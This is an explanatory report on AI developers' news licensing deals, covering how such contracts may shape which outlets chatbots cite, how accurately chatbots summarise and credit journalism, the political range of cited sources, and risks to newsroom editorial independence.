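The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that developers let rightsholders ask whether their websites were scraped, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. Without an answer, a publisher negotiating a training licence doesn't know whether it is selling new text or permission to keep text the developer already has.

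## What the deals change in answers about news

When OpenAI signed a contract with Axel Springer in 2023, Axios described it as partly a way to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate by using vetted journalism. This requires ChatGPT to find articles from outlets whose owners have a contract with OpenAI and summarise them correctly. OpenAI's products cite these outlets unusually often, but researchers haven't established how much of this the contracts cause. A contract can help a chatbot find the right article, but the chatbot may still summarise it incorrectly.

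### How a contract could affect the choice of sources

Chatbots don't search for every answer. For *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia studied how people use chatbots for political information by observing just over 2,000 people as they wrote their prompts. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Websuche im KI-Chat* (2026), the chatbot retrieved sources for only 43.3 percent of the prompts, but for 95.4 percent of those that explicitly mentioned a time. A question about today's vote in parliament will therefore almost always trigger a search, while a chatbot may answer a general question about a party's tax policy from training alone, with no links to any outlet.

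Training on a newspaper's archive doesn't teach a model to cite it reliably. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (2025), Proma, Pate and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to prove or disprove political statements with headlines from ten news outlets. The paper doesn't mention giving the models web search. Of the 4,096 headlines that OpenAI's model supplied, 3,990 had no close match in a news database. The database search may have missed some real articles, but most of the headlines were probably invented. A chatbot needs retrieval to cite real articles dependably, so a contract is most likely to matter for retrieval.

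| Step | What the software does | What a contract could change |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for matching articles in an index or feed | Adds paywalled or blocked articles |
| Ranking | Orders the results and keeps a few | Moves partner outlets up the list |
| Writing | Has the model answer from the chosen passages | Very little |
| Display | Adds links, names and quotations | Allows longer excerpts and logos |

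A partner could gain citations simply because the software can now read its articles, even if it doesn't rank them above equally useful ones from other outlets. OpenAI promised no such priority when it announced the Axel Springer deal, but an unnamed source in a news report said the publisher's articles would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT's search results, according to *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

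### Axel Springer in German answers

In Germany, researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research put news questions to ChatGPT for five weeks and collected more than 24,000 answers. They used both the website and the API, which other companies' software uses to send questions to OpenAI's models. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues report that outlets with licensing agreements appeared more often in answers from the website than in answers from the API.

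Axel Springer's newspapers Welt and Bild received about 13 percent of all references on the website and 2 percent in the API, according to The Decoder. Welt was the most cited source on the website and Bild the fifth, but in the API they ranked 61st and 158th.

Axel Springer's share of references was more than six times as high on the ChatGPT website as in the API. A contract that covered ChatGPT but not the API could produce this difference, but the website also favoured well-known news outlets that have no known contract with OpenAI. Germany's public broadcasters received 34.6 percent of references on the website, almost three times their 12.2 percent share in the API, which relied more on Wikipedia and little-known local sites. The contract may explain why the difference was larger for Axel Springer, but so could any other feature of the website's search that favours Welt and Bild.

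The API is a weak stand-in for "ChatGPT without the contract", because chatbot websites and APIs also differ on subjects that have little to do with news deals. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, ChatGPT cited 641 English-language domains, while the OpenAI model tested through the API cited only 21. Google's chatbot and API cited almost equal numbers, 468 and 457. The OpenAI gap could come from the ChatGPT product, from a difference between the underlying models, or from both. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, also finds that the sources an API cites are a poor guide to those that users of the matching chatbot see.

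It is more informative to compare ChatGPT with other companies' chatbots. The German think tank Agora gave 675 prompts to five systems, asking for the latest news on subjects such as migration and business, with links. The PR agency Fink & Fuchs summarises the results:

| System | Most cited outlet | Different domains cited |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Welt | 120 |
| Google AI Overviews | Tagesschau | 258 |
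| Perplexity | Tagesschau | 117 |
| Claude | ZDFheute | 209 |
| Gemini | Deutschlandfunk | 173 |

ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined, while the other four systems all cited a public broadcaster most. Agora's researchers suggest that the Axel Springer partnership may be one reason. Welt's reputation or audience can't easily explain the result, because the other systems could have used the same information to rank it. OpenAI's search system might still rank Welt highly for some technical reason. But two German studies with different methods have now found Welt at the top of ChatGPT's list, and the contract is the most obvious difference between Welt and other outlets.

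### British outlets with and without contracts

The British evidence is less clear. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews and analysed more than 2,500 links. Its report, *Revealed* (2026), found that ChatGPT cited The Guardian, an OpenAI partner, in 58 percent of its answers, but Gemini cited it almost as often, in 53 percent.

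The Guardian seems to do well with or without a contract, but Gemini isn't a clean comparison because the newspaper had also joined Google's paid pilot, announced the month before IPPR published its results. The Guardian is also free to read online, which makes it easy for any chatbot to use.

Contracts don't explain the results for other British outlets well. Reuters and The Independent, which have no known contract with OpenAI, ranked second and third in ChatGPT, ahead of the Financial Times, which has one. The Sun, owned by OpenAI's partner News Corp, appeared in only 1 percent of answers. If OpenAI gives its partners an automatic advantage, it is too small to make The Sun appear often.

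The Guardian was also prominent in chatbot answers before it signed a contract with OpenAI in February 2025. *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus* (Vogler, Udris and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of the 2024 British election, in which about a third of the sources that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were established news outlets such as the BBC, The Guardian and The Independent.

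IPPR's results for the BBC are better evidence that access matters. The BBC is Britain's most popular news outlet and has tried to block AI companies. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it in the test, while Perplexity cited it in 36 percent of answers and Google AI Overviews in 52.5 percent of the 61 overviews Google produced. IPPR says that ChatGPT seems to have respected the BBC's wishes. A publisher that refuses access can therefore disappear from a chatbot's answers, and it could return either by signing a contract or by unblocking the crawler without one.

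### The same outlets in different chatbots

The largest academic dataset comes from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask a question, receive answers from two AI models and choose the better one. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations in answers from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models to questions asked between March and May 2025. About 9 percent of the citations (32,865) were to news outlets.

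Yang didn't examine licensing, but he listed the 20 outlets that each company's models cited most, and these lists can be compared with known contracts. An outlet missing from a list had no larger a share of citations than the outlet in 20th place.

| Outlet | OpenAI contract | Share of news citations: OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | None known | 22.8% | 0.9% or less | 1.5% |
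| AP | Yes | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Financial Times | Yes | 7.0% | 0.9% or less | 0.8% or less |
| Axios | Yes | 6.7% | 0.9% or less | 0.8% or less |
| Time | Yes | 3.9% | 0.9% or less | 0.8% or less |
| BBC | None known | 0.8% | 0.9% or less | 3.2% |
| The New York Times | No, suing OpenAI | 0.4% or less | 0.9% or less | 1.7% |

Eleven of the 20 outlets on OpenAI's list belonged to its partners, and together those 11 received 39.1 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models. The same outlets received at most 12 percent from Google's models and 9.1 percent from Perplexity's. Fame alone can't explain a gap this large, because outlets such as the Financial Times are equally well known whichever company's models cite them.

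The comparison favours a large gap because it starts with the outlets that OpenAI's models cite most. This can be misleading. Reuters, for example, tops OpenAI's list by a wide margin, but is only seventh on Perplexity's and missing from Google's, yet it has no known contract with OpenAI. It has one with Microsoft, whose search engine Bing supplies ChatGPT with results, according to Vogler and colleagues. That contract might help Reuters in ChatGPT, but nobody has shown this. OpenAI's search may also favour news agencies and short, factual reports, which would help AP and Axios too.

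Perplexity's results weaken the idea that chatbots generally favour partners. None of its news partners at the time, including Time, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times, was among the 20 outlets its models cited most. The models cited the BBC most, although it threatened Perplexity with legal action that year. Under its early contracts, Perplexity shared revenue with partners when an answer used their articles, so it had less reason to favour them than it would have had if it paid a fixed fee.

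Yang's data also complicate the Hamburg result, because the OpenAI models cited partners very often even though the answers came from a testing platform rather than the ChatGPT website. If contracts are the reason, they also affect answers outside the website, and comparing the website with the API would miss part of their effect.

### What the 48 percent figure means

The most widely quoted figure comes from two marketing companies, OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which analysed 129.3 million citations from seven AI search products in June 2026. In ChatGPT, news pages from OpenAI's partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48 percent more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any AI deal.

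But the same partners' pages also had a 46 percent advantage across all seven products. If OpenAI's contracts were the main cause, the advantage should be much smaller in the other products. The 46 percent includes ChatGPT, which supplied more than half of the partners' citations, but the advantage seems to hold without it. Excluding ChatGPT leaves about 11.5 citations per page for partners and 7.5 for publishers without deals, based on the study's other averages, an advantage of roughly 50 percent. Large, well-known publishers are more likely both to sign deals and to attract citations, and that could account for the whole ChatGPT figure.

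Publishers that signed only with OpenAI provide better evidence of a contract effect. Their pages received 112 percent more citations in ChatGPT than those of publishers without deals, but 45 percent more in the other products. If the 45 percent reflects their general popularity, ChatGPT cited them about 46 percent more often than expected from their popularity. Publishers that signed only with Google had no such advantage in Google's products, and those that signed only with Perplexity had an advantage of 6 percentage points in Perplexity.

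This comparison removes much of the effect of fame, but it could still mislead. Publishers that signed only with OpenAI may have more pages of the kinds ChatGPT tends to cite. A few very popular websites could also account for most of the difference. OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe their findings as an association, not proof of cause.

The study also counts only pages that received at least one citation. Suppose ChatGPT cites 100 of a newspaper's pages ten times each. If a contract then leads it to cite another 100 pages once each, the newspaper's total rises from 1,000 citations to 1,100, but its average per cited page falls from 10 to 5.5. The average could therefore fall even when a publisher benefits, or rise only because fewer of its pages are cited.

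Few of these citations seem to be to news. Lists of the best products, buying guides and reviews made up 58.8 percent of citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles made up 5.1 percent. The study sorts pages by their web addresses, so it may miss news articles with no date in the address. Still, the most cited pages included software reviews on TechRadar and insurance guides on Forbes Advisor. An advantage for such pages is weak evidence of which publishers ChatGPT will cite about a major news event.

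BuzzStream, which sells marketing software, compared OpenAI's partners with the websites that ChatGPT cited most. By contrast, it found little correlation between having a contract and the number of citations. It gives no figure for the correlation, so readers can't tell whether its data rule out an advantage of 48 percent or are too noisy to show one.

Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that OpenAI's contracts increase citations of some partners, and the evidence is strongest for Welt. The evidence that all partners benefit is much weaker, and there is little sign of such an advantage at Google or Perplexity.

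### A test that could settle the question

Researchers could get a much better answer by following the same outlets before and after they sign. They would ask each chatbot a fixed set of news questions every day, starting months before a contract takes effect, and record the sources. Because they can't know which outlets will sign next, they would have to track many from the start.

To measure a contract's effect on citations, researchers need to compare the newspaper that signed it with similar newspapers that didn't, and to check other chatbots, where the contract shouldn't matter. Comparing one newspaper before and after its contract isn't enough, because developers change their software often. OtterlyAI and PressRanger note that ChatGPT's citation behaviour changed on 8 August 2026, so a newspaper that signed that week might gain citations for reasons unrelated to its contract.

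In this invented example, a newspaper signs with OpenAI, and the figures show the share of answers that cite it or its competitors:

| Chatbot and outlet | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, newspaper that signed | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| ChatGPT, average similar newspaper | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| Other chatbots, newspaper that signed | 5% | 6% | +1 point |
| Other chatbots, average similar newspaper | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

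The newspaper gained 6 points in ChatGPT, 4 more than similar newspapers that hadn't signed a deal. Those newspapers gained 2 points, perhaps because ChatGPT began to cite more news. In other chatbots, the newspaper also gained 1 point more than its competitors, perhaps because it broke an important story. Subtracting that point from the 4 gives a best estimate of 3 points for the contract's effect, half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would show.

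Researchers could study how a publisher's contract with OpenAI affects citations by comparing its free and paywalled articles. If the contract only gives OpenAI access to paywalled articles, citations of those should rise while citations of free articles stay about the same. If OpenAI ranks its partners higher, citations of both should rise. A publisher may also unblock OpenAI's crawlers when it signs, so the study should include outlets that unblocked them without a contract.

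The deals that OpenAI and Apple made with publishers in November 2026 could be used for this test, but only by someone who was already recording answers that cited those publishers. OtterlyAI tracks citations for its customers and may have suitable data. OpenAI could run a better test by turning off any advantage for partners in a random sample of searches and comparing the results, but it has not published such an experiment.

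### Finding the right article

Citing reliable outlets more often would help users only if the answers were also correct. In the most detailed recent test, chatbots' biggest weakness was finding the right source.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI over 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers took articles from six regional BBC services and used a language model to write multiple-choice questions about details such as a date, a place or a number of detainees. All six models answered the same 2,100 questions with web search turned on, usually within a day of the article's publication.

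| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are high for questions about events after the models' training ended. Earlier systems scored roughly 70 to 80 percent on comparable tests. The multiple-choice format raises scores, though. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a one-day check, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13 percent, and the average drop was 16 to 17 percent.

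The six models answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly on average. More than 70 percent of these errors happened because the software retrieved the wrong source or failed to retrieve a relevant one. When it found the right article, the model nearly always picked out the correct answer. This supports the idea that contracts can improve accuracy. If better access had prevented every retrieval failure, the error rate would have fallen to less than 4 percent.

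A licence would prevent only some of those failures. It helps if a paywall or a block kept the software from reading an article, but not if the software had access and wrote a poor search query or ranked another page higher. Suzgun and colleagues note that the test favoured developers with better access to the BBC. That could partly explain OpenAI's low scores, since ChatGPT seems to have no access to the BBC's articles. But Gemini never cited the BBC in IPPR's test either, and Google's models still scored among the highest in this one.

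BBC citation rates in the study ranged from 0 to 28.5 percent, even though every question came from a BBC article. The models must have found many of the answers in other outlets, which had reported the same facts.

Local coverage was harder to replace. The models got 79 percent of the Hindi questions right, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often reported different details. A contract with a large Hindi newspaper could plausibly improve those answers more than another contract with an American one, provided that the software searched the Hindi articles first.

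### Quoting and crediting the right outlet

A chatbot can get the facts right and still misrepresent a newspaper, for example by crediting the wrong outlet. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested this in March 2025. They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave excerpts to eight chatbots, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and several often gave invented or broken links.

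Contracts didn't prevent these mistakes. The San Francisco Chronicle belongs to Hearst, an OpenAI partner, and allowed OpenAI's search crawler to visit its site. ChatGPT still identified only one of ten excerpts from the Chronicle correctly, and it didn't link to that article. Time had contracts with OpenAI and Perplexity, but neither company's chatbot identified all the excerpts from Time.

Few people ask a chatbot to trace a passage to its source, so the error rate for ordinary questions was probably lower. The test still shows that a publisher can have a contract and an open website without being credited reliably. Developers have improved their search tools considerably since then, so the 60 percent figure is out of date.

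In a test closer to everyday use, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and lifted its usual blocks so that they could read its website. Its journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of the answers. Vogler and colleagues note that the chatbots gave wrong figures and attributed quotations to BBC articles that didn't contain them. The test helps in judging licences because the chatbots had the kind of access a contract provides, at least to the BBC's public pages, and still often misreported its journalism.

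The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC then repeated the test on a larger scale with 22 public broadcasters. According to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), 45 percent of the four chatbots' answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy, such as outdated information. The broadcasters who judged the answers compete with chatbots for audiences, so they had some reason to be strict, but many of the errors were easy to check.

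The Swiss results look much better. Vogler and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about news in German and French in July 2025, and more than 90 percent of the answers they checked were correct. But they didn't check whether the answers represented the cited articles accurately. An answer that gave the correct vote count but credited it to the wrong newspaper would count as correct in the Swiss study and fail the EBU's test.

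This difference also helps explain why Suzgun and colleagues found such high scores a few months after the EBU reported so many problems. Suzgun's team tested newer models, and picking one fact from five options is easier than writing several accurate, well-sourced paragraphs. Chatbots have improved since 2025, but the high scores don't measure how often a current chatbot misquotes a newspaper or drops an important qualification.

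### Why a licence can't guarantee a faithful summary

A licensing deal can supply the model with the right article. The model then writes a new text, which also depends on its training and the other retrieved articles.

If a newspaper reports that prosecutors are "considering" charges against a minister, the model may write that they have charged the minister, perhaps because such stories often end that way. If another retrieved article describes charges against a different minister, the model may combine the two. It may also summarise the first article correctly but attach its link to a sentence from the second. In each case, the newspaper supplied accurate text, but the reader got a false impression of what it had reported.

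Users' questions can also introduce errors. Suzgun and colleagues subtly changed facts in some of their questions, as a user might when misremembering a story. Models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on the altered ones. The most vulnerable model accepted false premises 64 percent of the time. If a user asks why a minister resigned when the minister had only threatened to, the chatbot may explain a resignation that never happened and show a licensed article alongside it.

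Publishers can negotiate some protection against inaccurate answers. Software can fairly easily check that a quotation matches the article word for word, and it can even more easily copy a passage straight into the answer without the model rewriting it. Checking a paraphrase is harder because the software has to decide whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. A contract that permits long excerpts therefore allows more reliable answers, although it also gives readers less reason to visit the newspaper's site.

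A publisher could also ask for regular tests of how accurately the chatbot represents its articles, a deadline for fixing reported errors, and a right to withdraw if the error rate is too high. The developer would probably refuse to promise that every summary will be correct, since it can't control each answer. But it could agree to a limit on errors, such as significant errors in no more than 2 percent of the answers sampled each month. Developers and publishers have not announced such a limit in their major deals, though private contracts may contain one.

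### Which viewpoints users see

Favouring partners could narrow the range of outlets that users encounter. In Yang's data, 67.3 percent of news citations by OpenAI's models already went to their 20 most cited outlets, compared with 31.9 percent for Google's models and 28.5 percent for Perplexity's.

Yang also calculated the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every cited outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet receives nearly all of them. OpenAI's models scored 0.83, Perplexity's 0.77 and Google's 0.69. Contracts may have contributed to OpenAI's high score, but Reuters, which had no contract with OpenAI, received more than a fifth of its models' citations.

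The political effect of a contract depends on which publisher signs it. In Germany, OpenAI's first partner publishes two conservative newspapers, and both appear prominently in ChatGPT. In Britain, ChatGPT's most cited source is the left-leaning Guardian. IPPR found that The Telegraph appeared in 4 percent of answers, GB News in 3 percent and the Daily Mail in none. ChatGPT could therefore push readers in different political directions in the two countries without anyone at OpenAI choosing that result.

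Researchers disagree about the overall balance. Yang describes a "pronounced liberal bias" in all three companies' citations. He measured each outlet's politics by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter:

| Models | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 75.2% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 72.8% | 1.2% |

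In Yang's figures, most citations went to centrist outlets such as AP and Reuters. OpenAI's models gave left-leaning outlets a smaller share of their citations than other companies' models did, and all the models very rarely cited right-leaning outlets. Google's published shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one must be wrong. Calling the pattern a bias requires a standard for a fair share, which Yang's figures don't include. A chatbot that chose sources only for reliability might also cite few right-leaning American outlets if fewer of them have high reliability ratings.

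In the Hamburg study, the outlets that ChatGPT cited were politically close to the German average, with most scores between 3.89 and 3.98 on a seven-point scale. But a chatbot that cites only one left-wing and one right-wing newspaper can have the same average score as one that cites 20 outlets from across the spectrum. An outlet's general politics also reveal little about a particular article, and even less about the chatbot's summary of it.

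Users can ask for a wider range of sources, with mixed results. When Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues requested more varied sources, ChatGPT's website listed 1.9 times as many sites and the API 1.4 times as many. The additions included strongly partisan outlets, web addresses that didn't exist, and news-pravda.com, a site with reported links to the Russian government. Agora found that Claude repeatedly cited the Pravda network, which includes that site, without being asked for unusual sources. Relying on licensed publishers would keep out most propaganda and fake sites, but it would also exclude many good small outlets.

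Yang's results show a similar trade-off. OpenAI's models cited the highest share of high-quality news sources, 96.2 percent, but the fewest outlets, 707. Perplexity's models cited 1,430 outlets, with a high-quality share of 89.7 percent. A developer could reduce this trade-off by licensing many reliable outlets of different sizes and politics, but it would have to negotiate with publishers it has mostly ignored.

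Chatbot answers can lack a small country's own perspective even when they cite respectable journalism. In the Swiss study, 44 percent of the prompts were explicitly about Switzerland, but Swiss media received only 15.3 percent of ChatGPT's citations, while foreign media received 57.9 percent. When the researchers asked what the Swiss army would spend more money on, ChatGPT cited Reuters, AP, the Financial Times and The Independent. None of the four is Swiss, and only AP and the Financial Times are OpenAI partners. Perplexity cited Swiss media more often, at 21.9 percent. OpenAI has no known Swiss partner, but contracts are only part of the explanation, since ChatGPT also cited Reuters and The Independent.

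Developers may feel little pressure from users to offer a wider range of news sources. In 1,534 comparisons on AI Search Arena in which both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between which answer people preferred and the political leaning or quality of its news sources. People tended to choose the longer answer.

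## Whether the deals affect editorial independence

AI developers license journalism from publishers whose reporters also investigate those developers. Editorial independence means editors decide what to publish without regard to who pays their employer. A deal could weaken it if editors fear losing the income, if reporters come to rely on the developer's software, or if the developer funds particular newsrooms. Journalists might also start writing what chatbots tend to cite, or avoid some stories without anyone telling them to.

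There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer using a content deal to stop or change an article, and OpenAI's partners have published plenty of criticism of the company. But nobody seems to have measured whether they would publish more criticism without the money.

### Fear of losing the income

An editor might drop an investigation of OpenAI because the publisher wants its contract renewed. Good evidence of this would be a message from an executive to an editor, or a developer cutting its payments after an unwelcome article. The largest publishers have little reason to protect a contract this way, since their known fees from each developer are about 1 percent of revenue or less. A small or loss-making publisher has more reason to, especially near the end of a contract. Some terms are short. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) reports that The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas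 Thompson, said OpenAI could train on the magazine's stories for only two years and would then destroy its copies.

For that report, researchers interviewed 34 people in 2024, mostly news executives and editors, along with six former executives of technology platforms. The interviewees were anonymous and weren't a representative sample, but many had dealt with Google and Facebook when those companies were paying publishers. Google promised publishers $1 billion over three years in 2020, and Facebook promised the same amount for journalism in 2021. A year later Facebook decided not to renew the licensing agreements for its News tab. In 2023 Google paused licensing arrangements with California outlets while it fought a state bill that would have made it pay for news.

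Facebook had lost interest in news and Google was resisting a law, so neither was reacting to a particular article. Developers may likewise care more about publishers' lawsuits and lobbying than about their reporting, and a publisher can give up a lawsuit without restricting what its reporters write. One former platform executive told the Tow Center that OpenAI's contracts were obviously "no-sue deals". OpenAI had signed two deals before The New York Times sued it and signed 15 more in the following 16 months. The lawsuit can't explain all of them, because OpenAI was also building a search product in that period. But an executive whose company had a deal also thought OpenAI partly wanted protection from lawsuits.

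Several executives had learned to treat money from technology companies as temporary. One chief executive had regarded a Facebook contract as "transactional and almost certainly transitory" and never expected it to be renewed. A publisher with that attitude is less likely to build its budget around a developer's fee. Nonprofits may have less choice about relying on such fees. A board member of one nonprofit industry group said the group might not exist in five or ten years unless technology companies paid for it to have a role in AI.

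### Dependence on the developer's tools

A newsroom that uses a developer's software every day may find it hard to end their deal, even if the licence fee is small. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reports that Vox Media planned to use OpenAI's technology to improve advertising and match shoppers with recommended gifts. If those products work well, ending the deal would cost Vox Media advertising and shopping income as well as the fee.

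Software can also affect the reporting itself. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI* describes how journalists at the German newspaper Welt use AI to help them notice developments, sort sources and judge what is reliable before they write. At Le Monde, editors use ChatGPT models with the newspaper's own style guide to speed up translation into English. An editor can check a translation against the original, but would find it much harder to notice that a reporter had passed over a good story because of the software.

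Researchers could test for this bias by giving a newsroom tool pairs of claims that differ only in the company named, such as OpenAI or Google, and checking whether it flags claims about one company as doubtful more often. No newsroom appears to have published such a test.

Axios, the American news site, gave all its staff OpenAI's business software in January 2025. Axios (2025) told readers that it saw AI as a way to create, distribute and earn money from its journalism, but "not to report stories". That distinction has since become less clear. CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) describes Robert Sanchez, a local reporter in Colorado, using ChatGPT for a story about AI in policing. It helped him draft a public records request and later establish that the agency had left out three files, which he obtained the same day.

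That made his reporting more thorough. A reporter investigating OpenAI would have good reason not to do the same, because the request and the documents would pass through OpenAI's software. Axios's local editor says that reporters don't have to use AI in their reporting. But the company's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, said at an event hosted by OpenAI that staff had no choice about embracing the technology.

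### Writing what chatbots cite

Publishers have a financial reason to write for chatbots if their contracts pay according to use. Axel Springer's contract includes "kickers", extra payments that rise as OpenAI uses more of the publisher's articles, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Tow Center. If a publisher's subjects or formats changed more after such a contract began than those of similar outlets without one, that would be evidence of an effect on editorial decisions.

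Facebook set a precedent in 2016 by paying publishers to use its video service, Facebook Live. One executive told the Tow Center that their outlet withdrew because it was making poor videos that it couldn't use anywhere else. An AI specialist at another publisher thought newsrooms should change what they produce if their audience wants something different, but not because a technology company pays them to.

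Usage-based payment would probably affect consumer journalism first, because most AI citations to licensed publishers are to product lists, buying guides and reviews. A newspaper could respond by publishing more insurance guides and fewer court reports, without covering OpenAI more favorably.

So far publishers seem to be moving towards formats that chatbots can't easily replace. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) cites a survey of 90 publishers by Digiday and the marketing company Braze, in which respondents reported emphasising newsletters for members, their own research and data, and podcasts. The paper's economic model predicts a similar shift towards each outlet's most loyal readers. AI summaries can therefore change what newsrooms produce whether or not they have a licensing deal, and any comparison of coverage before and after a deal has to allow for this.

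### OpenAI's funding of Axios

Axios is the most direct case, because OpenAI pays to start newsrooms at a company that regularly reports on it. Under a three-year deal announced in January 2025, OpenAI agreed to fund local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. This was OpenAI's first publisher deal to include newsroom funding, although Google had paid for three newsrooms at the newspaper group McClatchy in 2019, according to Axios (2025). The companies added nine more newsletters in 2026. Axios expects to be in 43 cities by the end of the year, so OpenAI will have helped start about 30 percent of its local operation.

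In return, OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free articles, and ChatGPT can summarise and link to them. Neither company will disclose the price or say whether the contract prevents Axios from suing OpenAI.

VandeHei said at the start that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI" and that Axios planned to keep the first four newsrooms if the funding ended after three years, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). He expected a newsroom to take about three years to approach or reach profitability. By August 2026 he was telling CJR that it would be "a great success" if each city made a profit within five years. Axios Local had more than two million subscribers and was still losing money.

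If the later estimate is right, OpenAI's funding could end two years before a newsroom can support itself. Axios would then have to cover the losses, close the newsroom or ask OpenAI for more money. Its owner, Cox Enterprises, bought Axios at a reported valuation of $525 million and could probably afford the losses. But Axios laid off 10 percent of its staff a few months before the OpenAI deal and cut another 11 jobs in 2026, so its local reporters can't be certain that Cox would pay.

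VandeHei says the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. A clause forbidding OpenAI from trying to influence coverage would have required little of Axios and given its journalists a term to cite in a dispute.

Axios has continued to publish damaging news about OpenAI, including allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenagers' suicides and the company's court battle with Elon Musk. However, its national technology reporters wrote much of this coverage, and OpenAI doesn't specifically fund their jobs. The local coverage is stronger evidence of independence, because reporters in cities where OpenAI helped fund Axios's work have covered fights over data centres, which AI developers need. CJR didn't compare their articles with those of local competitors, so Axios may have been gentler.

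OpenAI's money may influence who reports local news more than it influences what they write. Axios picked the first four cities, and none is usually considered short of local news coverage, except possibly Huntsville, which has no daily newspaper. A funded newsroom may therefore take readers and advertisers from others in the same city. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition representing more than 3,000 newsrooms, objects that a direct partnership with an AI company helps only the outlet that signs it.

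### Grants through nonprofits

OpenAI also supports newsrooms through intermediaries. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for its technology. In July 2026 it added $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The first grant led to direct funding for 31 of the project's more than 50 member organisations.

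OpenAI and Microsoft gave the Lenfest Institute $10 million, half in cash and half in credits. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) lists the first recipients as Chicago Public Media, The Minnesota Star Tribune, Newsday, The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Seattle Times. Each was to receive $500,000 to hire an AI specialist.

An intermediary gives newsrooms some protection. If the American Journalism Project chooses the recipients, OpenAI can't easily punish a newsroom for an article. But OpenAI can decline to renew the whole grant, which would affect dozens of newsrooms at once. The credits also encourage newsrooms to build their systems on OpenAI's technology, and the project now wants to develop shared products for many of its members.

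Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calculates that OpenAI has distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms through these two organisations and a fund of its own. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and urges caution. He thinks newsrooms shouldn't refuse money from companies they dislike, because readers might then doubt that they could cover those companies fairly, or assume that they endorsed the donors they accepted. Tofel discloses that both organisations have hired him as a consultant.

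OpenAI has also funded the study of journalism ethics, giving $395,000 to an initiative at New York University. No evidence has come to light that a grant depended on coverage or that grant-funded newsrooms avoided stories their competitors ran, either of which would suggest that such gifts affected reporting.

### What journalists objected to

The strongest protests came after The Atlantic and Vox Media announced their OpenAI deals on 29 May 2024. The next day, unionised staff at The Atlantic complained of management's "complete lack of transparency" and demanded to see the terms (NewsGuild of New York, *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI*, 2024). They had mostly learned about the agreement from other news outlets, and when they asked questions, management and OpenAI referred them to that reporting.

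In a union statement quoted by Slashdot, Vox Media staff said the company had informed them of its OpenAI deal "without warning". New York Magazine, which Vox Media owns, had been negotiating a new union contract since March. Its journalists had proposed rules for AI and waited more than two months for a reply, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *New York Magazine Union Demands Transparency on Vox Media's OpenAI Partnership* (2024). The company signed with OpenAI while they waited.

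About two months later, dozens of Atlantic journalists sent management a letter with more specific complaints, Harrison Dupré reports in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*. They said ChatGPT was inventing links to partner publications, including The Atlantic, and sending readers to other sites' summaries of its reporting. They also objected to OpenAI's demand for New York Times reporters' notes in the copyright case. Business Insider's union also worried that OpenAI might be "downplaying rather than elevating our works", according to CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*.

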